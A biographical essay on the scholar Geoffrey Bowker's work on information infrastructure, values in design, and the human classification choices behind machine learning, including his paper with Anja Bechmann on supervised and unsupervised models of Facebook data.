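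Edwards and colleagues define cyberinfrastructure as the organisational practices, technical infrastructure and social norms that together let scientists work smoothly at a distance. They think it is a mistake to ask whether a problem is social or technical, because people can often solve the same problem either way. For example, two groups of scientists with incompatible databases can agree on common categories, which is slow and may require both groups to change how they work. Or a programmer can write software that translates between the two databases, and the scientists can carry on as before.

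Their account of growth comes from the historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power. First, someone builds a complete system in one place. Other inventors had already made light bulbs, but Thomas Edison designed generators, cables and bulbs together and sold lighting as a service. Then people copy the system elsewhere and adapt it to local conditions, and rival versions appear. Dozens of early electrical systems ran at different voltages, some on direct current and others on alternating current.

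Occasionally one system displaces all the others. More often, someone builds a gateway, a device or standard that lets incompatible systems work together. The rotary converter, which turned alternating current into direct current on a large scale, allowed rival electricity networks to connect. The shipping container linked transport by lorry, train and ship. Edwards and his co-authors reserve the word "infrastructure" for these linked networks. No single owner controls them, so their operators have to coordinate.

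People also have to agree on gateways and use them. Gateways work best when they let users work in their own way. E-mail spread because people can use it for almost any task, whereas programs that impose one way of working have mostly failed to become infrastructure. Scientists in different fields often exchanged data in Excel spreadsheets because everyone already knew the program, even though better formats existed. Once enough of them relied on it, switching became difficult. Economists call this path dependence, and they disagree about how often it leaves people with an inferior technology.

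Major infrastructures have typically taken forty to fifty years to spread, and by that measure cyberinfrastructure was very young. In a chart comparing it with electric power and computing, the four authors named many scientific systems but put question marks in place of consolidated networks.

### Who loses, and what the NSF should do

New infrastructure also harms people. Railways ruined some of the towns they bypassed, and someone without a bank account pays more to cash a cheque and may find it harder to get credit. Edwards and his colleagues used Star's word "orphans" for people who do not fit an infrastructure that others depend on. They also warned that cyberinfrastructure would produce entrenched interests, just as California's water projects had created a class of large farming businesses that became powerful enough to resist changes in water policy.

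Among scientists, the most obvious losers are those who prepare data for others. The NSF had urged researchers for years to record metadata, but most had neglected it. Recording metadata benefits strangers and takes time the researcher could have used to write a publication. Many scientists also regarded data as their private property, at least until they had published their results. Even when they shared the data, another group might need more effort to make sense of them than to collect its own.

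The advice to the NSF follows fairly directly from this:

- Require grant holders to share data, but also work with universities to reward them for it, since a requirement alone would cause resentment.
- Train information managers, who had mostly drifted into the job from computing or from a science.
- Fund some projects for longer than the usual one to five years.
- Encourage projects to report their failures honestly.
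- Compare existing projects, and include social scientists in them from the start.
- Keep standards flexible, and bring in institutions that usually miss out.

Some of this would have meant more work for people like the authors, but the argument about incentives does not depend on that. This argument is the most useful part of the analysis because it explains why better software would not have been enough. The historical model is a less reliable guide to the future because most of its examples are infrastructures that succeeded, and a funder needs to know how they differed from those that failed at the same stage. The authors recognise that failures have lessons too, but give few examples.

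They also recommend "growing" infrastructure instead of building it to a central plan. Their own history complicates this advice, because the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, grew from local parts, but a powerful funder made people join. When American universities were reluctant to share their computers over the network, the government agency that funded them refused to buy them new machines until they had used up the network's resources.

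Lynch thought the workshop's findings deserved more readers, and said so in *Understanding Infrastructure Workshop Report Available*, a notice to librarians and network specialists. Two years later, Edwards, Bowker and colleagues (2009) proposed an agenda for infrastructure studies in *Introduction*, which opened a special issue of the *Journal of the Association for Information Systems*.

### The Values in Design workshops

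Bowker also wanted to change how people learned to design such systems. He told Nas that he began to organise more interdisciplinary gatherings in 2003. With Star and Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who works on privacy and technology, he developed a series of international workshops for graduate students, partly funded by the NSF. The workshops brought together students from different disciplines to examine how social and political values enter information systems, and how designers might choose those values deliberately. The Society for Social Studies of Science mentioned the workshops when it awarded him the Bernal Prize.

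The 2007 workshop report has a simple example of such a choice. Travellers carry adapters because plugs and sockets differ from country to country. Manufacturers could instead fit each device with a plug that changes shape, or builders could install sockets that take any plug. All three solutions work, but the traveller pays for the first, the manufacturer for the second and the owner of the building for the third. An engineer who treats the adapter as the obvious answer has also decided that the traveller should pay.

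Bowker recalls that computer scientists and sociologists found it hard to understand each other at the early gatherings. This was partly because of their training. Edwards and his co-authors observe that designers seldom learn to see the social and organisational side of their work. Users often cannot say what they need in terms a designer can act on. The two groups also want different things from a discussion. A sociologist can finish by showing that a category serves some people better than others, but a programmer still has to decide what to put in the data field.

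One remedy came from Scandinavia, where the law required employers to involve workers in designing new workplace technology. Ethnographers there and elsewhere had learned to act as go-betweens, explaining users' work to designers and technical limits to users. Bowker had co-edited a 1997 book on this problem, subtitled *Beyond the Great Divide*.

He thinks the disciplines came to understand each other better as they had more contact. This is an organiser's recollection, and it is weak evidence about whether the students later built different systems. When Nas asked him in 2020 why decades of research on the ethics of technology had not changed more, he laughed and said, "I know, the revolution did not happen."

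### Pittsburgh

Bowker and Star moved to Pittsburgh's School of Information Sciences in 2009. Star took the Doreen E. Boyce Chair in Library and Information Science, while Bowker's post belonged to a five-year programme funded by the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation, according to the University Times' *What's New?* (2009). He planned to work with scholars in several disciplines to find out what new kinds of knowledge they could produce with digital resources. One of his questions was whether intensive, long-term monitoring of ecosystems could support a new approach to sustainability policy.

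Star died the following year. In June 2011 Bowker gave the keynote at a conference in her honour at the University of California, Santa Cruz. UCSC Science & Justice's *The State of Science and Justice* (2011) still lists him under his Pittsburgh title. He left for Irvine at the start of 2012, less than three years into the Mellon programme.

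## What did he do at Irvine, and what has he said about artificial intelligence?

Bowker went to Irvine to launch the Values in Design Laboratory. He set it up with Judith Gregory, who had a doctorate in communication from San Diego and long experience in health informatics, and Cory Knobel, one of his co-authors on the 2007 infrastructure report. Irvine was also due to host the next doctoral workshop in the series he had started with Star and Nissenbaum. At these workshops, teams from different disciplines had about a week to produce a business proposal that served some social value, and entrepreneurs judged the results. One team designed a lending library through which people could borrow each other's tools and household appliances, according to a UC Irvine profile of Bowker from that time.

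In the same profile, Bowker illustrates his worry with a web search for Cameroon, where he had spent two years as a teaching adviser early in his career. The search brought up Wikipedia, the CIA and the US State Department, and the first Cameroonian site, the main newspaper, came several dozen results further down. He thought search engines did this "unwittingly", which made it a good problem for a laboratory that studied design.

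In 2013 he and Gregory founded a second group, the Evoke Lab and Studio, for people who wanted to make things as well as analyse them. According to its *Herstory*, the lab had three projects in 2015. Data/Self dealt with people who track their own behaviour, Knowledge Infrastructures with how computing tools and the sciences shape each other, and Emerging Configurations of Knowledge with computational media as a means of expression.

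Bowker also co-directed the NSF-funded Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society, which included researchers from universities and the IT industry, according to the University of Illinois. One of his examples from these years was cheap genetic testing, which can help people decide what to eat but can also raise their insurance premiums. In April 2018 he became a Donald Bren Professor, a title that only four others in his school had held. He marked the occasion with a lecture, "How the West Was Won by Data", which traced current news about data back to the eighteenth century. UC Irvine's *Geoffrey C. Bowker Recognized as Donald Bren Professor* (2018) reports that he planned to spend part of the professorship's funding on work in ethics and data science.

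### Who does the sorting in "unsupervised" learning?

The following year, he published his most direct work on artificial intelligence with Anja Bechmann of Aarhus University in Denmark. She did part of the research while visiting the Evoke Lab.

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and then labels new ones. In unsupervised learning, it gets no labels and looks for groupings in the data. Bechmann and Bowker argue in *Unsupervised by any other name* that people classify throughout the work in both cases, so even an unsupervised program depends on human help to find its categories. They were partly answering Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, and Bowker's old colleague Latour, who had argued from opposite directions that big data did not need large-scale classification.

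Classification starts when researchers collect data. Facebook had 2.3 billion active users in 2018, but anyone who studies society through Facebook has already divided it into users, who count, and everyone else. Classification continues when researchers clean the data. Bechmann and Bowker cite Antonia Walford's research on sensors in the canopy of the Brazilian rainforest, where staff routinely discarded readings outside a permitted range. This removes faulty readings, but also real anomalies before anyone can notice them.

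Training involves further choices. Florian Jaton studied computer scientists who had written a program for photographs with several objects in focus. No suitable set of examples existed, so they made their own. Reviewers rejected the work because the program did worse than its finely tuned rivals on photographs with a single object, the task the field already recognised. To get a new kind of program accepted, its inventors needed the authority to say what it should be tested on.

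### Four assumptions about the right answer

Developers use the term "ground truth" for the answers they treat as correct when they train and test a model. For a social media feed, these answers come largely from what users have already done, such as the posts they liked and the groups they joined. Bechmann and Bowker find four assumptions in this practice:

- There is a correct answer to find.
- A score can show whether the model has reached it.
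- People will repeat their past actions and preferences, even though they use social media for many purposes and in many settings.
- The people who build the system do not themselves influence what users do.

Suppose a woman reads about cancer every day for a month because her father is ill. A model trained on her reading from that month will classify cancer as one of her interests and show her more stories about it. If she clicks on some of them because they are at the top of her screen, the company's records will seem to confirm the prediction. Bowker and Star had used the term "convergence" for this kind of process when describing the effect of doctors' records on schizophrenia.

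Developers can partly check the last two assumptions. A company could give a random sample of users a feed without the predictions and compare what they read with what other users read. Companies routinely run such experiments, known as A/B tests. Bechmann and Bowker call the A/B test the fundamental social test of our time and object that hardly anyone regulates it.

### Sorting a news feed

Bechmann and Bowker divide the work into five steps to show where developers make choices: defining the task, assembling the data, selecting a model, preparing the data, and training and using the model. Developers may take these steps in a different order and often return to earlier ones. Bechmann and Bowker then follow the steps through two projects that used Facebook data from one of their laboratories. In each project, they took the position of a company that wants to profile people to target them.

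In the first project, the researchers wanted to find out what subjects people were seeing in their news feeds. They used a software package called text2vec to run latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard unsupervised method. It treats each post as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with a probability for each. If a post is 70 per cent football and 30 per cent money, and "goal" makes up 2 per cent of the words in the football topic and 0.1 per cent in the money topic, then the chance that any given word in the post is "goal" is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001, or about 1.4 per cent. The program is given only the words, and works backwards to find topics and mixtures that would make them likely.

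The program cannot determine from this how many topics there should be, so a person sets the number. Too few topics may put football and politics together, while too many split one subject into several that nobody can tell apart. People also decide which words carry no meaning and can be removed. Translating all the posts into one language makes them easier to compare but loses nuances of the original. The program returns unnamed lists of words, so someone has to read a list such as "goal, match, coach", call it "football" and perhaps file it under "sport".

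Bechmann and Bowker conclude that a seemingly unsupervised model has become "extremely supervised". They worry most about people at the margins, because whoever cleans the data is more likely to see a small group's way of talking as noise.

A related study, *Are We Exposed to the Same “News” in the News Feed?* (Bechmann and Nielbo, 2018), suggests how much such decisions can matter. The researchers examined fourteen days of news feeds from 1,000 Danes to see how many were in a "filter bubble", meaning that their feeds had little in common with other people's. Fewer than 10 per cent were in a bubble when the researchers compared the sources of links, but 27.8 per cent were when they compared the meaning of the content. A politician asking whether filter bubbles were a serious problem in Denmark could therefore get either answer from the same feeds.

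### Guessing who uploaded a picture

In the second project, the researchers used supervised learning to try to predict whether a man or a woman had uploaded a picture. They used ordinary pictures, not portraits. Their model was Inception v3, a convolutional neural network, which learns to detect simple patterns such as edges and combines them into more complex ones. Google researchers had already trained it on a large collection of labelled photographs. Developers often start from a pretrained model to save time, but they also inherit its earlier training, including undocumented biases.

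Bechmann had tried the same task before with other networks, and reported her results in a set of conference papers, Tiidenberg, Markham and colleagues' *Shifts In Socially Mediated Visual Cultures* (2017). She used about 350,000 images from 1,000 Danes. With profile pictures included, three networks were right between 65.7 and 66.9 per cent of the time. When she removed the profile pictures, balanced the numbers of men and women, and ran one of the networks again, its accuracy fell to 55.33 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

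The men's pictures that the network wrongly assigned to women included more babies than the men's pictures it classified correctly. The women's pictures it got wrong included more alcoholic drinks than those it got right. Bechmann called these results very preliminary, but they suggest that the network had learned a stereotype from the pictures people upload and misclassified the people who did not fit it. It also had only two categories to choose from, because she had copied the ones advertisers use.

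Even an accuracy of 55 per cent per picture could matter, because a company would have many pictures of each person. Half the women in Bechmann's sample had uploaded at least 150 that were not profile pictures. If the network's errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 pictures would be right about 86 per cent of the time. In practice they are not independent, because a father who posts one picture of his baby will probably post fifty. More data would therefore improve the company's guesses about most people but leave it consistently wrong about him.

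Better labels might help with some of this. In *Keeping It Real* (2017), Bechmann found that Inception v3 and two commercial services did poorly on Facebook images. She proposed labelling pictures by their social value to the uploader as well as by what they show. A photograph of two glasses on a table might then also be labelled a celebration. This would require still more classification by people, who would often have to guess.

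### How far the argument goes

Bechmann and Bowker present the two projects as illustrations, not empirical findings. They work well as illustrations, because one example is enough to refute the claim that an unsupervised model needs no human classification. They can't show how much each choice affects the result. To measure this, someone would have to change one choice at a time, such as the number of topics, and see which groups of people gain or lose.

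"Extremely supervised" also goes too far. Computer scientists call a method unsupervised when nobody has supplied the right answers, which was true of the news feed project. The person who sets the number of topics at fifty influences what the program finds but does not know in advance what the topics will be. In the gender project, people had decided before training began that there were two possible answers and which one was right for every picture. Anyone looking for the source of a bias should therefore look first at the labels in the gender project and at the cleaning and naming in the news feed project.

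In *Topic models do not model topics*, Shadrova criticises the method on linguistic grounds. She questions how researchers connect the lists of words to linguistic concepts and then use the lists as evidence. If she is right, careful records of who chose what would not be enough, because the lists might not represent topics at all.

Both models were standard tools of the 2010s, and some of the paper has dated. It uses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to repeat Nazi slogans within sixteen hours in 2016, to show how badly programs handle social cues. Chatbots are now far better at this, but the main argument applies to them quite well. A large language model first learns to predict the next word in text that nobody has labelled for the purpose. Developers then train it further, often using people's judgements of which answers are better. They choose and filter the text and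 write the instructions for the judges, so most of the five steps have a counterpart. Developers now also use other models for some of the filtering and judging. Somebody still chose those models, but it is now harder to say who made a given decision.

### Keeping the categories in order to check them

Bechmann and Bowker want developers to document the choices they make as they work. They think it is not enough for companies to publish their code, as many critics of algorithms want. They also want developers to put legally protected categories, such as race and sex, back into the data. For example, a bank's lending model might ignore race but use postcodes. If people of different races live in different areas, the model may still treat them differently, and the bank cannot find out unless it knows the race of its applicants. Bechmann and Bowker also want programs to look for groups that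 the law does not yet protect, such as people a company has predicted to be depressed or pregnant.

This is good advice for detecting discrimination, but it carries a risk that Bowker knew well from South Africa. A bank that records race to check its model also creates a list that someone else could use for another purpose. An independent auditor could hold the list as a safeguard, but people would still have to fit themselves into its categories.

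### Politics inside the computer

In his conversations with Nas in May 2020, Bowker compared criticism of Google's search engine to the arcade game Whac-a-Mole. Scholars such as Safiya Noble had shown that many searches gave racist results, but when Google corrected one error, another would appear. Bowker's Cameroon search is an example. If a search engine favours pages that many other sites link to, countries with few websites will do badly. An engineer could move the Cameroonian newspaper to the top by hand, but the next country would have the same problem.

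He also told Nas that politics used to depend on a public sphere in which people could discuss issues and reach decisions, and that it now happens "inside the computer". He wanted political strategies that would work there, at computer speeds. He was teaching a course on this theme called "Life at the Femtosecond" (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). He had given a lecture with the same title in Norway. The University of Oslo's *Life at the Femtosecond* (2019) summarises the lecture, which became a chapter in Volmar and Stine's *Media Infrastructures and the Politics of Digital Time* (2021).

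The chapter's best example comes from the stock market. Brad Katsuyama, a trader at the Royal Bank of Canada, noticed that shares on offer disappeared whenever he tried to buy them. Each order went to several trading centres around New York and reached some a few milliseconds before others. Faster traders used the gap to change their offers before the rest of the order arrived. Katsuyama solved this with a program that delayed parts of each order so that they all arrived together. Bowker points out that the "live" prices on the screen became real only after Katsuyama had added a delay.

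He argues that computers have created a new layer of reality, in which things happen too fast for people to perceive but still affect them. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading programs helped cause a trillion-dollar fall on Wall Street that lasted thirty-six minutes. The argument is less convincing when he extends it to machine learning, because the problem he describes there doesn't depend on speed. A model that predicts whether someone will repay a loan is based on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, which Bowker sees as the present taking over the future. A clerk with a ledger who refused loans to everyone from a certain street made the same assumption.

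The chapter also has some ironic remarks about superintelligence. Bowker quotes the roboticist Murray Shanahan, who suggests that many companies would regard an AI that needs no sleep or wages as the perfect employee. Bowker observes that slavery and empire, which people thought they had left behind, keep returning in such visions, along with machines that colonise the galaxy. In a note, he complains that computer scientists still reduce the brain to the firing of neurons and ignore the body's role in thinking. His objection is to copying the brain, which he presents as the accepted route to human-level AI, but developers have since made most of their progress by training models on huge amounts of data. Bowker does not appear to have published a view on AI alignment or on catastrophic risk from AI.

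### Retirement and recent work

Bowker retired in the early 2020s, and in February 2023 UC Irvine reported on a gathering of scholars in his honour. That year he published a chapter on the ends of computing in *The Ends of Knowledge*, a collection whose contributors ask what their disciplines are for and whether those disciplines have a natural endpoint.

He shared the 2024 Bernal Prize with Annemarie Mol, an anthropologist and philosopher who studies medicine. In his acceptance statement, which the Society for Social Studies of Science published, he names J. D. Bernal and Lewis Mumford as the writers who first drew him to the field. He says of Star, "This is her award as much as mine", and recalls that they had planned a book on the poetics of infrastructure. He also says he enjoyed his recent work with Gregory, which they had not published, especially because they felt no pressure to do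 so.

The statement includes a very broad claim, that information infrastructure underlies everything from the organisation of cells to the operation of the universe. Thirty years earlier, Bowker had studied how cyberneticians persuaded people that their vocabulary applied to everything, and his own claim would be a good subject for the same kind of study. His work on death certificates and metadata does not depend on this claim.

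In 2025 he returned to algorithms with John Seberger, a former doctoral student at Irvine who now works at Drexel University. In *Mirror, mirror. . . disco ball?*, Seberger and Bowker (2025) compare the profiles that companies build from people's data to the doppelgangers of folklore and fiction. A shopper's double might consist of her purchases, her searches and a guess at what she will want next month, and it affects which prices and advertisements she sees. They acknowledge that companies create these doubles for surveillance and profit, but they want people to get beyond revulsion and learn to live with the doubles, even playfully, as if in a dance. Bowker's attitude here is more relaxed than in his 2019 paper with Bechmann. It would suit the shopper better if she could see and correct her double, and the documentation demanded in the earlier paper might help her do so.

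Bowker has continued to write about computers since then. *Reckoning with Everything* (Merkle and Siegert, 2026), a collection on computing and culture, ends with his piece "What Computers Want". In February 2026 he discussed unfinished work on artificial intelligence, undersea network cables and the death of infrastructure at UC Santa Cruz. The announcement, *Work-in-Progress with Geoffrey C. Bowker* (UC Santa Cruz, 2026), also offers readers a new comic book about a graveyard of machines.
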